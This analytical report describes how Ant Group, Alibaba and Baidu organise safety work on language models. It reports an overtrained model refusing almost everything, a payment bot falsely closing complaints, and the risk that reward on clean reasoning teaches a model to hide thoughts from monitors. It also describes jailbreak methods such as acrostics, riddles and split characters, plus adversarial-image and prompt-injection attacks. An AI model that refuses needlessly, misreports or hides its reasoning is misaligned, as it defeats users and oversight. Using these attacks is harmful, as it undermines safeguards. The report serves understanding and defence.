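Ant's published performance figures for this system are self-reported. In 2018 the system scanned every transaction in under a tenth of a second, according to BestHub's *Ant Group Showcases AI‑Driven Risk Control and Leads ITU‑SG17 Security Standard Development*. ITU's *AlphaRisk*, a talk abstract from January 2019, puts its capacity at more than 100,000 transactions a second. By August 2022 the check took less than 10 milliseconds across billions of transactions a day, according to a conference talk by Li Junkui, then president of Ant's Security Business Group (AntTech's *Intelligent Risk Control Enters the 10‑Millisecond Era*). The limit is looser for card payments, for which Alipay offers merchants a decision within half a second.

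AntTech credits AutoPilot with reducing losses from 1 yuan in 100,000 to less than 1 in 200,000 around 2017. The 2019 abstract gives a rate of less than 0.01 basis points, or 1 in a million. In 2020 Alipay reported a rate of less than 0.64 in 10 million, about one-eightieth of the 2017 upper bound.

None of these statements defines a fraud loss. Alipay has promised since 2005 to refund customers in full when somebody uses their account without permission. But Li described a shift since 2016 from stolen accounts to scams and illegal gambling, in which customers make the payments themselves. If the loss rate counts only unauthorised payments, it could keep falling while scammers take more money.

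Scams also changed what risk control has to do. Li said that the usual signals are of little use when the real owner is holding the phone, and that a platform has to change the victim's mind as well as block the transfer. Li also wanted machines that could understand human intent, so Ant was already interested in what people say and mean before it had a chatbot to protect.

### Three things called Tianjian

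In 2022 Tianjian was a content filter that checked text, images, audio, video and user behaviour for material such as false information, harassment and obscenity. AntTech's *Ant Security's Tianjian Content Risk Control System Receives Five‑Star Rating* describes how Tianjian's text classifiers handled disguised banned words, such as those written with variant characters. The image classifiers attached several labels to each picture, which staff could combine differently for each service. CAICT gave Tianjian five stars, the top rating, for text and images in its 2022 evaluation of content-review services.

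The testing part began separately in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, when Ant Group launched an AI security testing platform with CAICT and Tsinghua University. AntTech's *Highlights from the 2022 World AI Conference* calls the product "AntJian", which appears to be a half-translation of Yijian. The platform attacked AI models with altered inputs and helped developers strengthen them. Its first available function tested robustness, meaning how well a model copes with such inputs, according to Help Net Security's *Ant Group supports industrial collaborations in the digital economy*.

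Ant then extended both products to language models. AntTech's *Key Insights from Wang Weiqiang's Speech on Large‑Model Security* summarises a speech in which Wang, chief scientist of Ant's Security Lab, presented the result. Tianjian became the defence platform and Yijian 2.0 the testing platform, and Ant calls the two together Ant Tianjian. "Tianjian" in an announcement can therefore mean the old content filter, the new defence platform, or the combined platform.

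Wang's reason for the extension was that content teams used to police what users posted, but now the company's own model writes the text and the company is liable for it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI place this responsibility on providers.

The table lists the parts of the new platform beside their likely predecessors. Ant has not published a technical history, so the connections are inferences from names and functions.

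| Part | What Ant had before | What it added for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Classifiers for banned text and images | Checks on a user's intent and on the model's answers |
| Testing | Robustness tests for AI models | Generated prompts that try to provoke harmful answers |
| Data cleaning | Large collections of labelled risky content | Screening of a model's training data |
| Knowledge base | Knowledge graphs that helped classifiers recognise content | Material for answering sensitive questions |
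| Safety training | No clear predecessor | Training a model to give safer answers |

The guardrail and the tests draw most clearly on Ant's earlier risk-control work. Safety training is the most novel part because it changes the model instead of inspecting its inputs and outputs. In 2024, Tsinghua researcher Li Qi described a similar pattern across the industry, saying that many companies were adapting their existing expertise in data, information and system security to large models (AntTech's *2024 Large Model Security Practice Whitepaper Unveiled at the World AI Conference*).

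### Inside the platform

Ant's work on a model begins with its training data. The company has a pipeline that can screen billions of risky samples a day and label them in detail. Wang said this "data detox" greatly lowered the rate of risky output from the raw model, but AntTech's summary doesn't give the rate before or after.

Ant also contributed to research on a less resource-intensive way to find bad data. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and a phrase usually gets its own token only if it is very common in the text used to build the vocabulary. An obscene slogan with its own token is therefore a sign of polluted data. According to CAICT's survey of industry practice, Tsinghua, Nanyang Technological University and Ant used this idea to detect polluted tokens automatically. CAICT also cites the research's finding that up to 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's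 GPT models was polluted.

Ant's engineers next train the model for safety through fine-tuning and preference training. The preferences can come from people or from another AI model. The engineers also train the model on attacks that worked, so that it learns to resist them.

Yijian supplies those attacks. By 2023 it had more than a million test cases and dozens of methods for provoking bad output, according to AntTech's *Ensuring Trustworthy and Secure AI*. It sorted risks into 199 subcategories under content, data and ethics. Version 2.0 generates tens of thousands of new test samples a day and scans a model before deployment. New samples matter because a developer can train a model to pass a fixed test without making it much safer. But many of the samples may still be variations on the same few tricks.

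After deployment, three defences surround the model:

- *Fence defence* looks for risky intentions in what a user types.
- *Rapid defence* lets staff respond quickly to a new kind of attack.
- *Scenario defence* takes context into account, since a question about drug doses means one thing in a hospital and another in a chat about parties.

The fence resembles the classifiers around Ant's assistant Zhixiaobao. Rapid defence has a counterpart in payments, where Ant retrains its fraud model daily because fraudsters change their methods.

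Ant has a safety knowledge base and a module for risky questions, which it uses when a question is too sensitive for the model to answer unaided but too ordinary to refuse. The system checks the query against them and uses what it finds to guide the answer. Wang said the purpose was to steer the model towards positive values, which suggests that the knowledge base serves content compliance at least as much as factual accuracy. The system might, for example, draw on prepared material when a customer asks about a disputed border or whether to put her savings into one fund.

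Ant reconstructs attacks on the live system to find out how they worked, then uses them to improve the defences. It follows much the same cycle for payment fraud, where it learns from victims' reports that something went wrong. But most of the model platform's examples come from Ant's own tests, so they mainly cover dangers that its staff have already imagined.

### Customers and evidence of effectiveness

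By July 2024 more than 20 outside institutions in finance, healthcare and government were using Ant Tianjian, according to a white paper that Ant wrote with Tsinghua University, Zhongguancun Laboratory and others. Shanghai First People's Hospital used the platform to keep medical answers safe and professional and to protect patients' privacy. The paper also covers Ganfutong, a government-services assistant whose defences address hundreds of content risks and can handle up to 500,000 simultaneous attacks. The 500,000 figure measures capacity, not the share of attacks blocked.

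The five-star rating from CAICT is the best outside evidence for any version of Tianjian, but it covers only the older content filter. CAICT was also not fully independent, since it launched the testing platform with Ant that same year. There appears to be no comparable public rating of the language-model platform. Ant mostly reports the number of samples, tests and risk types, and says little about how many attacks get through or how many harmless questions the guardrail blocks. It disclosed more about its fraud detection in 2019, when it published the scores of eleven versions of its detector on seven consecutive days.

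### The DeepSeek R1 test

CAICT and Ant also jointly tested DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. They tested the version with 671 billion parameters and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. CAICT included the result in a November 2025 report and called it a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

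The risk is new because many guardrails check only the user's question and the final answer. A reasoning model can give an acceptable answer after several paragraphs of reasoning about a banned subject, and some chatbots show those paragraphs to the user. A company therefore has to filter the reasoning as well to comply with content rules.

The 6% figure is hard to interpret because ChinAI's account doesn't include the number of prompts, their subjects or a definition of "sensitive". Such a rate would be remarkably high for everyday questions about cooking or travel, but remarkably low for questions about Tiananmen Square. It would also help to know how many final answers had the same problem and how other reasoning models did on the same prompts. Ant also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells guardrails and builds models that compete with DeepSeek's. The result is good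 evidence that sensitive material can appear in R1's reasoning, but weak evidence of how often users would encounter it.

CAICT's survey describes work by OpenAI and the research group LASR Labs on monitoring a model's reasoning alongside its output, to catch models that appear to obey the rules but break them in substance. Ant and CAICT had the same sort of material in their tests, but as far as the published result shows, they sorted it by topic and did not look for signs of deception.

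### The security lab and the team that builds Ling

Ant's security units have gone by several names. Zhao Wenbiao was chief scientist of "Alipay Security Lab" in 2020, Li ran the "Security Business Group" in 2022, and Wang presented the model platform for Ant's "Security Lab". By July 2026 an "AI Security Lab" was releasing guardrails for AI models and agents. Ant has not said publicly whether this is the older lab renamed, a team inside it or a separate unit.

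Ant Group (2026) says the AI Security Lab's work is rooted in more than two decades of experience in payment safety, data security and privacy. The lab's guardrails already protect Alipay's AI payment service and the health app AQ. One of them, SingGuard-NSFA, screens AI agents' actions before they are carried out, while the related SingGuard filters text and images for illegal material, privacy violations and copyright infringement. This company document supports a claim about where the lab's expertise came from, but it does not establish whom the lab reports to.

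A different team builds Ant's main language models. NetEase's *Ant Group Unveils World's Latest Trillion-Parameter Open-Source Language Model* credits Ling-1T, released in October 2025, to the Bailing team, which takes its name from the Ling models' Chinese name. Ant Group (2025) lists two related families, Ring for reasoning and Ming for several kinds of media. The AI Security Lab publishes its guardrails under inclusionAI, the open-source label that Ant also uses for Ling.

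How the Bailing team and the security staff divide the safety work is not public. Most likely, the Bailing team trains the models and the security staff provide cleaned data, attacks and test results. Wang's list of methods includes forms of training that change a model's parameters, so security staff must have either done some of that training or worked closely with the people who did. Yijian scans models before deployment, but Ant has not said whether a bad result can stop a launch.

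Ant's AI researchers and fraud controllers were already working together in 2019. The fraud paper from that year lists researchers in Ant's AI department, with offices from Hangzhou to Seattle. They were building tools for risk control, while people with a background in risk control are now building tools for AI.

### Does any of this concern a model's own goals?

Ant uses the vocabulary of alignment. Wang spoke of human alignment, and the 2024 white paper names value alignment as an aim. One of its three pillars is controllability, meaning that people can understand a system and intervene in it. In practice, the methods teach a model which answers to prefer but do not examine its goals.

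Ant's earlier framework leaves even less room for the question. AntTech's *Advancing Trustworthy AI to Industrial-Scale Applications* explains that in 2022 Ant defined trustworthy AI by robustness, explainability, privacy protection and fairness. Explainability could help researchers discover what a model is trying to do, but a bank is more likely to want it to justify refusing a loan.

Ant's most relevant work comes from another security unit, Tianchen Lab. In August 2024 its deputy director, Zhong Zhenyu, presented a framework for using large models in specialised jobs (AntTech's *DKCF Trustworthy Framework for Large Model Applications and AI Security Practices*). Zhong started from the premise that models can't reliably detect the limits of their own knowledge. The lab therefore breaks a task into small steps and checks each against a standard procedure. If a model lacks the information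 or ability to complete a step, the check should expose the gap and send the task back for correction.

Zhong also warned against giving a model unrestricted access to tools and documents, because a model that got around its safeguards might leak secrets or gain extra powers. To address this, Ant bases each permission on the requester's identity and credentials, and places checkpoints where nothing can bypass them.

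These measures can also detect failures that involve no attacker. A step-by-step check could catch the payment bot that falsely closed complaints by comparing its message with the ledger and finding that no refund had gone out. The check would work whether the bot was confused, badly trained or deceptive, but it would not show which, so it would give engineers little help in fixing the cause.

The security units have announced no experiments on deception or resistance to shutdown. The Bailing team may do such research separately, since a model's developers would be the natural people to do it. Tianchen Lab has applied its framework to Ant's security operations, where AI agents sort alerts drawn from billions of log entries a day.

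## Alibaba: the security department, the AI governance lab and the Qwen team

Alibaba, the online-shopping company that created Alipay, divides its work on model safety among at least three groups. Alibaba Security polices shopping platforms such as Taobao and Tmall, mainly for fraud, account theft and fake goods. The AI Governance and Sustainability Lab (AAIG) builds filters, tests and training methods. The Qwen team trains the company's language models and also does a good deal of safety work itself, so model safety at Alibaba is not left to security staff alone.

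Alibaba has published no chart showing how the security department, AAIG and the Qwen team relate. One of AAIG's main papers carries the name "Alibaba AAIG", but the entry *Constructive Security Alignment (CSA)* on HyperAI, a third-party reference site, credits the same work to Alibaba's "Security Department". This evidence is thin but fits the lab's original purpose, so AAIG probably belongs to Alibaba Security or works closely with it. Alibaba has not disclosed whom either group reports to.

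### A lab for honest trade

AAIG's launch statement survives in *阿裏(09988.HK)成立人工智能治理與可持續發展實驗室*, a notice from the Hong Kong broker uSMART. Alibaba wanted the lab to build trust in the digital economy, punish conduct that harmed merchants and users, and protect innovation. The lab had more than 100 algorithm engineers, whose research fields included adversarial learning, algorithmic fairness and explainability, and the joint analysis of text, images and other media. The statement does not mention language models.

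It also had a working product, Green Net (綠網), which detects risky content. Alibaba was using Green Net in more than 200 settings inside and outside the group, and it had reached over 10,000 corporate customers. AAIG therefore started much as Ant's Tianjian did, with a content filter and people who knew how users try to evade such filters.

### Oyster and the case against refusal

Alibaba founded AAIG to go after offenders, but in later work the lab's researchers question part of that outlook. *Oyster-I* (2025) criticizes most safety training for treating risky questions as attacks and teaching models to refuse them. The researchers argue that many such questions come from people who are distressed or misinformed, such as a parent asking about an unproven remedy for a sick child. A flat refusal gives the parent no information and may send them to a less careful source.

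The researchers trained a model, Oyster, to give such people safe and useful answers. They scored each answer by the user's satisfaction minus twice the risk. A safe answer that fully satisfies the user scores 1, while a dangerous answer scores −1 at best. A safe but useless refusal scores 0, so Oyster gains nothing by refusing everything.

The training examples came from repeated drafting. In one case, a food manufacturer asks what to add to its products so that customers keep coming back. The first draft recommends a mix of sugar, salt and fat that people will crave. An automatic evaluator flags this as unsafe, and the second draft curtly tells the manufacturer to obey the law. Another evaluator then assesses the answer's helpfulness. The system revises only the part of its strategy that concerns helpfulness, so that it can't undo the safety fix, and the third draft suggests savoury ingredients,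 contrasting textures and openness about sourcing. Oyster learned which answers to prefer from comparisons between drafts. The seed data held 33,170 examples, of which only 2,200 were jailbreaks.

AAIG tested the result on 383 questions: 101 harmless ones, 182 that were well meant but risky, and 100 attacks. Each came with a profile of an imagined user, such as an unemployed ride-hailing driver. Two trained raters independently judged whether each answer was safe. They also put themselves in the user's place and rated how willing they would be to use the system again. These are the human ratings for five of the six models:

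| Model | Safe answers | Willingness to return (0 to 1) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyster, built on Qwen3-14B | 95.0% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-14B without the extra training | 83.0% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 | 87.5% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 93.5% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Oyster and GPT-5 tied, although an automatic judge had put GPT-5 ahead by 0.61 to 0.56. The raters were more satisfied with GPT-5, but Oyster was safer, especially against attacks. They accepted 90% of Oyster's answers to attacks, compared with 73% of GPT-5's. The tie depends on counting risk double, so a developer who cared less about risk would prefer GPT-5.

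After the extra training, Oyster's score on a test of common sense fell from 84% to 75%, while its average for mathematics and programming rose from 87% to 93%. Most of that gain comes from a single programming test on which Qwen3-14B had scored 70%, despite scoring 92% on a harder version of the same test. A fault in the scoring or the format of the answers seems a more likely explanation than the researchers' suggestion that safety training may have improved Oyster's logic.

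Judging whether an answer is safe can also be harder than the scores suggest. In one example, an employer asks how to avoid hiring people from Henan province without saying so. A version of Oyster built on a DeepSeek model warns that this is illegal and proposes lawful criteria instead, including fluency in a local dialect. *Oyster-I* presents this as a safe answer, but a dialect requirement could keep out most applicants from Henan.

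### Riddles, acrostics and a new filter

AAIG also still studies attackers. In *Strata-Sword*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2025) sorted 15 kinds of jailbreak by how much reasoning a model needs to recognise the harmful request. The simplest state the request openly. Harder ones shuffle its words or bury it in a long text, and the hardest hide it in program code or spread it over a conversation. The team also devised three attacks specifically for Chinese, using methods that Chinese content moderators would recognise. One breaks characters into their components, another hides the request in an acrostic poem, and the third turns it into a lantern riddle, a traditional word puzzle.

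Most of the 23 models in the test refused open requests but complied more often as the puzzles got harder. Alibaba's own Qwen3 models did the same, while the Oyster versions resisted much better. But AAIG built both Oyster and the test, and the model that judged the answers had also helped prepare Oyster's training data, so the human ratings are better evidence for Oyster. The Qwen3 result may be more revealing, because it shows that AAIG can publish weaknesses in another Alibaba team's product. It is not publicly known whether the Qwen team changed anything in response.

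The lab's closest successor to Green Net is YuFeng-XGuard, a guardrail built on Qwen3 and trained on 2.8 million examples. It sorts risks into 28 categories, including drug crime, defamation, phishing and unlicensed financial advice. According to *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the first token it produces is a verdict, so a service can block a message almost immediately. If a moderator wants to know the reason, the guardrail can then generate an explanation. A customer can also add or redefine a category in plain language without retraining the model. For example, an online pharmacy might allow questions about doses that a toy shop would block.

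All 28 categories describe what a text is about or what it might help someone do, and none covers a model that deceives its user or developer.

### The Qwen team's own guardrail

The Qwen team had released its own guardrail three months earlier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) credits 43 people, none of whom is among the 13 people credited on Strata-Sword. That suggests two separate teams, though the author lists can't rule out uncredited cooperation.

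Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial. The controversial label covers cases that reasonable customers might judge differently, and each customer can decide whether to block them. To find these cases, the team trained one strict model and one lenient model, and marked as controversial any text that the two classified differently.

The Qwen team's list of harms includes "politically sensitive topics", which the team defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. On the team's own Chinese test of political prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model reached an F1 score of 88.6 out of 100, while rival guardrails scored between 5.7 and 48.3. Because the test is in-house, outsiders can't easily check whether it also counts true but unwelcome statements. Both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security staff evidently work on content compliance.

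One version of Qwen3Guard checks a chatbot's answer token by token as it appears. In about 86% of test cases, it first flagged a problem in the same sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the unsafe content. It can also check a model's reasoning, where CAICT and Ant had found sensitive material in DeepSeek's R1. Unsafe reasoning proved harder to detect, and Qwen3Guard caught it within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases.

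The Qwen team then used the guardrail to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. At first, the model earned a reward of 1 if the guardrail judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. It learned to refuse almost everything, and its refusal rate for answers given without visible reasoning rose from 13% to 97%. The team therefore changed the reward so that an unsafe response scored −10 or lower, a refusal scored −5 or lower, and any other response was scored on helpfulness.

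| Training of Qwen3-4B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to a large Qwen model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Reward for safety only | 100% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Reward for safety and helpfulness | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

The combined reward clearly worked, but how well it worked depends on which of the two judges is used. The team emphasises the more favourable result, which came from WildGuard, an outside guardrail.

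AAIG tackled the same problem with Oyster, and the two papers appeared about a month apart. Both teams wanted a model that neither helps with harm nor refuses unnecessarily, and each developed its own method. The Qwen team's method rewards clean-looking reasoning, so a model might learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which would make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. The team's tests of safety, refusals and general ability would not detect such a change.

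### Two layers of protection

Alibaba publicly describes its safety work by stage of a model's life rather than by company department. *Alibaba has proposed a governance path for AI* (Liu, 2024) reports that Qian Lei, a vice president, described two layers at a seminar in December 2024. In the inner layer, the model itself, staff screen and label the data, add safety material during training, and assess the model before launch to make sure it passes on each type of risk. The outer layer consists of guardrails around the finished model, with daily inspections to check that they work as intended.

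Alibaba also published a report with the China Electronics Standardization Institute on the development and governance of large models. It was the third year in a row that Alibaba had published research on AI governance. The director of AliResearch, Alibaba's policy institute, described an approach built around computing power, algorithms and data, in which synthetic data could extend what models can do and reduce some safety concerns.

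It would be tidy if the Qwen team handled the inner layer and the security staff the outer one. The published work shows a different picture:

| Group | Inner layer | Outer layer |
|---|---|---|
| AAIG | Oyster's training, jailbreak tests | Green Net, YuFeng-XGuard |
| Qwen team | Safety training of Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard |
| Alibaba Cloud's AI platform team | Protection of data and models during training | Checks on models in use |

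*Core Technical Interpretation and Best Practices of Responsible AI* covers a conference talk in which Lin and Zhang presented the cloud team's tools for keeping data confidential, content compliant and customers' models safe from theft. Lin ran the cloud company's AI platform, so the cloud team was a fourth group involved in model safety.

The overlap makes it hard to say who is responsible for any particular product. The papers do not establish which guardrail protects the Qwen app or who does the assessment before launch. The work has nonetheless satisfied the authorities. Alibaba's *Business integrity* reports that Qwen models were among the first to earn the higher level of certification under China's national standard for generative AI safety.

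Responsibility is easier to trace at the top. The board's Compliance and Risk Committee and its Sustainability Committee oversee data security, cybersecurity and technology ethics, among other subjects. According to Alibaba's environmental, social and governance report for fiscal 2025, a working group handles such matters day to day, a committee of managers sets goals, and the Sustainability Committee reports to the board. Alibaba also has a technology ethics committee. These arrangements indicate where a serious problem should be escalated, but not who can stop a release.

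### What users of Qwen may not do

Alibaba's *Model Governance*, the company's public rules for Qwen, deals mainly with misuse by customers. It prohibits harm to minors, invasions of privacy, the promotion of violence or self-harm, fraud and disinformation, and human trafficking and other exploitation. It also bars customers from using Qwen to infer people's emotions at work or in education unless the law allows it. The wording of this last rule closely resembles a ban in the European Union's AI Act, so Alibaba probably wrote the rules with foreign customers in mind.

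Some uses count as high-risk. A qualified professional must review Qwen's output before anyone relies on it for a medical, legal or financial decision. Customers must not use Qwen to interfere with power grids, hospital databases or voting machines, and should avoid using it for official police work or surveillance without explicit permission. Alibaba places responsibility on the people and organisations that deploy Qwen.

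The rules do not cover biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. They prohibit bypassing security safeguards but do not cover how much Qwen could help a hacker or how Alibaba would measure this. Nearly every danger listed comes from people who have bad intentions or trust the model too much.

Alibaba enforces the rules through automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. It can issue warnings, remove content, restrict or close accounts, and take legal action, much as an online marketplace does with dishonest sellers. The text gives these powers to "the Qwen model", presumably by mistake, so the rules don't identify the department in charge.

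Closing an account also does little about a model that people can download. Alibaba releases many Qwen models with open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and remove the guardrails around it. By 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions. When people run their own copies, the Qwen team's safety training is the only safeguard Alibaba controls, and users can weaken even that by retraining the model.

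### The reorganisations of 2026

Alibaba reorganized its AI business three times in 2026. In March it created the Alibaba Token Hub, which combined its foundation models, the service that rents them to developers, and its AI applications. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives the group's mission as "creating, delivering, and applying tokens".

Caixin's *Alibaba Revamps AI Structure With New Tech Committee* (2026) reports that chief executive Eddie Wu set up a technology committee for AI in April and took charge of it. Li Feifei became head of technology at the cloud business. Li's predecessor, Zhou Jingren, now leads the unit that develops the company's large models, according to Caixin's automated summary. Zhou is also a core contributor to Qwen3Guard, so at least one senior executive on the model side is credited on safety research.

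The third change, reported in Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), combined the company's model labs, the Qwen consumer business and the office-task agent QwenWork into a segment called AI Labs and Applications. E-commerce and cloud computing are separate segments.

Alibaba's descriptions of the new groups cover models, products and revenue, but do not assign responsibility for safety. The people who train Qwen and those who run its main app now belong to the same segment, which could make it easier to coordinate the two layers of protection. If AAIG remains with the security department, it probably advises them from outside the segment.

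The new segment is also under pressure. It lost 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter on Alibaba's preferred measure of profit, more than four times its loss a year earlier. In August it released the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Max, less than three months after the previous version. Any assessment before launch has to fit into that schedule, whoever carries it out.

Qwen models are now used on the platforms that Alibaba Security polices. About 250 million people have tried shopping with the Qwen app's agent. Instead of deceiving shoppers directly, a dishonest seller could now hide instructions for the agent in a product listing. That would be both marketplace fraud and prompt injection, and Alibaba has not said publicly whether its security department or the Qwen team would be responsible for stopping it.

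## Baidu: adversarial machine-learning tools and the defences around ERNIE

Baidu, the search company behind the ERNIE models, began its work on model safety with image recognition. Its researchers released AdvBox, a free toolbox for fooling neural networks, in March 2018, a year before Tencent's Keen lab published its attacks on a Tesla. By 2023 Baidu was also selling filters and tests for chatbots. These products use little of AdvBox's mathematics, but Baidu still tests models by attacking them.

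Baidu X-Lab, a research lab in Beijing, published the AdvBox papers. Baidu Security (百度安全) sells the chatbot products, along with fraud control and data protection. X-Lab's research subject suggests that it belonged to Baidu Security, but its papers don't name a parent department.

There is better evidence that security staff work on ERNIE. In Baidu's 2023 white paper on securing large models, *大模型安全解决方案白皮书*, Baidu Security says its products build on two decades of security work and its experience of protecting ERNIE. The white paper comes from the company itself, but it is also a sales brochure, and it does not cover whom the unit reports to or how it shares the work with the ERNIE team.

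### How AdvBox fools a classifier

A user gives AdvBox a trained image classifier and a picture that the classifier labels correctly. The toolbox then searches for an adversarial example, which is an altered copy that the classifier labels differently and whose difference from the original is below a limit, ε (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, *Advbox*, 2020). AdvBox can measure that difference by the number of pixels changed, the overall distance between the pictures, or the largest change to any one pixel.

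The simplest of its six attacks is the fast gradient sign method, which comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong. The attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to increase the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

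Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, measures how the loss changes with a small change in each pixel. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss.

A simple classifier might take four pixels, *a* to *d*, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, compute 2*a* − *b* + 3*c* − 2*d*, and label the picture "cat" if the result is positive. A picture with the values 0.50, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.45 scores 0.10, so it is labelled "cat". With ε set at 0.02, the attack darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the other two, giving 0.48, 0.62, 0.18 and 0.47. The score falls to −0.06, so the picture is no longer labelled "cat", although each pixel changed by only 2% of the brightness range.

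Goodfellow and colleagues argue that real networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in roughly this linear way. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output if they all push it in the same direction.

AdvBox works with models built in six common frameworks, including TensorFlow, PyTorch and Baidu's own PaddlePaddle. It also includes six defences. The standard one is adversarial training, in which a developer adds altered pictures, with their correct labels, to the training data.

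### Attacks outside the laboratory

The gradient method needs the model's parameters, which a cloud company keeps private. A second paper, *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020), describes a way round this. The attacker trains a model to imitate the cloud service, uses this copy to compute the altered picture, and sends the picture to the real service. More than 90% of such pictures fooled image classifiers from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. The attack needs one or two queries per picture, presumably not counting those used to build the copy, compared with an average of 104,342 for an earlier method.

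X-Lab also built demonstrations for AdvBox:

- *Face recognition.* An altered photograph made FaceNet, a widely used recognition model, misidentify a person.
- *The "stealth T-shirt".* At the Defcon China hacking conference, the team showed a printed pattern that hid its wearer from a camera's person detector. In a test with two men, the detector lost whichever of them stood behind the pattern.
- *Deepfake detection.* This was a free online service for spotting swapped faces, so it was a defence, not an attack.

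### A benchmark that separates safety from security

X-Lab's second project, Perceptron, measures how well a vision model copes with altered pictures. According to the documentation, *Perceptron Robustness Benchmark*, the user chooses a model, a picture, a type of alteration and a criterion for failure, such as a wrong label. The team ran a standard classifier, InceptionV3, on 50,000 pictures:

| Alteration | Correct labels |
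|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Brightness | 60% |
| Contrast | 55% |
| Random noise | 52% |
| Rain | 51% |
| Snow | 40% |
| Rotation | 30% |
| Blur | 20% |

People could still recognise the pictures. Goodman and colleagues call tests like these "safety-related", because rain and blur can occur without an attacker. They call tests that compute changes from the model's gradients "security-related". They considered the safety tests more practical, since attackers rarely obtain a model's parameters. So in 2020 a security lab was arguing that failures without an attacker deserved more attention. Zhuque's catalogue of threats, by contrast, lists a model's misjudgments as the result of an attack. But Perceptron covers only misread pictures, not models that read their instructions correctly and pursue the wrong goal.

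The same paper recommends blurring incoming pictures as a defence against adversarial noise. But blur also damaged InceptionV3 more than anything else in the table, so a developer would have to choose its strength carefully or train the model on blurred pictures first.

Goodman and colleagues also proposed a development process for machine-learning services, with staff training and security requirements at the design stage, defences during coding, robustness tests before release, and attack detection afterwards. The entry for "product release" is "N/A". The test results could inform a decision to launch, but nothing in the process would stop a launch if they were bad.

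Both projects seem to be inactive. AdvBox's code last changed on 15 February 2023, according to the *AdvBox* entry in a catalogue of AI software. The *AdvBox* entry on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, attributes 300 of the 351 recorded changes to one account, so the toolbox may have lost its main author. AdvBox still requires a 2018 version of TensorFlow. Perceptron's last recorded change was in August 2022, according to *perceptron-benchmark* on ecosyste.ms, but that record dates from March 2023 and would not include later changes.

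### From pixels to sentences

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts in the way an image can be altered by making every pixel 2% brighter. Replacing even one word is a discrete change that may alter the sentence's meaning. Gradients can still help an attacker who has a language model's parameters, but most people who attack a chatbot just type a prompt, such as a swindler's request for a fraud script written as television dialogue. X-Lab had begun working on text by 2020 with FastWordBug, a method for generating adversarial text against language software.

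It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. AdvBox compares two labels, which a computer can do without error, but someone has to read a chatbot's answer and decide whether it is harmful. Baidu Security wanted to automate that step because its tests produce far too many answers for people to check. The white paper describes a system that combines the verdicts of three judges. The first looks for stock refusals such as "Sorry" or "As an AI language model", the second is a small language model trained on labelled answers, and the third is a group of large models that reason through each answer. The large models wrongly flagged many answers that took an acceptable position but touched on a dangerous subject.

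The image work survives mostly as a routine of generating attacks in bulk, finding the ones that succeed, and giving them to the people who train the defences. Baidu Security calls the attackers its "blue army", after the colour given to the enemy in Chinese military exercises. A Chinese blue team therefore does what English speakers call red teaming. Baidu Security's system starts from public collections of attack prompts, adds risky topics from the news and social media, and has a language model write new variants. There is no public evidence that AdvBox's code or staff moved to this work.

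### Five lines of defence

The white paper appeared on 24 August 2023, nine days after China's rules on generative AI took effect. It sets out five defences for generated content. The five are products as well as a summary of Baidu's practice, so the claim that all of them protected ERNIE in this form is an inference.

The first defence comes before training. Baidu searches the training text for harmful passages with a classifier built on ERNIE and trained on examples from its content-moderation business. It also uses a list of sensitive words, because staff can update a list faster than a classifier, and removes personal information. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) confirms that the company still uses both rules and models to remove unsafe training material.

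Two more defences deal with the user's question. The first gives prepared answers to common "red-line" questions and uses keyword rules to divert other sensitive ones, for example to a standard reply. The second classifies a question by subject, such as politics or pornography, and separately by intent, such as malicious or neutral, so in principle the system can treat a student who asks about drug laws differently from a dealer who wants to evade them. It can also rewrite a risky question to make an acceptable answer more likely.

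The fourth defence is standard safety training, which fine-tunes the model on vetted answers and then rewards the responses that people prefer. The last defence checks the finished answer against a dictionary of high-risk words, removes any it finds and rewrites the text.

Three of the five defences depend partly on word lists, which are quick to update but easy to evade. Baidu acknowledges that automatic filters handle metaphor and sarcasm poorly, and that strict intervention can make a model less creative. It does not publish error rates. The white paper's outline of a test report gives the minimum numbers of test questions and of risks found as "xx".

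Baidu Security applies fraud control to ERNIE's users too. When Baidu opened trial applications for the chatbot, it received a flood of new accounts, some of which broke its rules. Its risk-control service looks for mass registrations, stolen accounts, automated questions and attempts to copy the model's answers in bulk. The service uses evidence such as device fingerprints and network data, so it can block a user without examining the conversation.

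### Selling the defences

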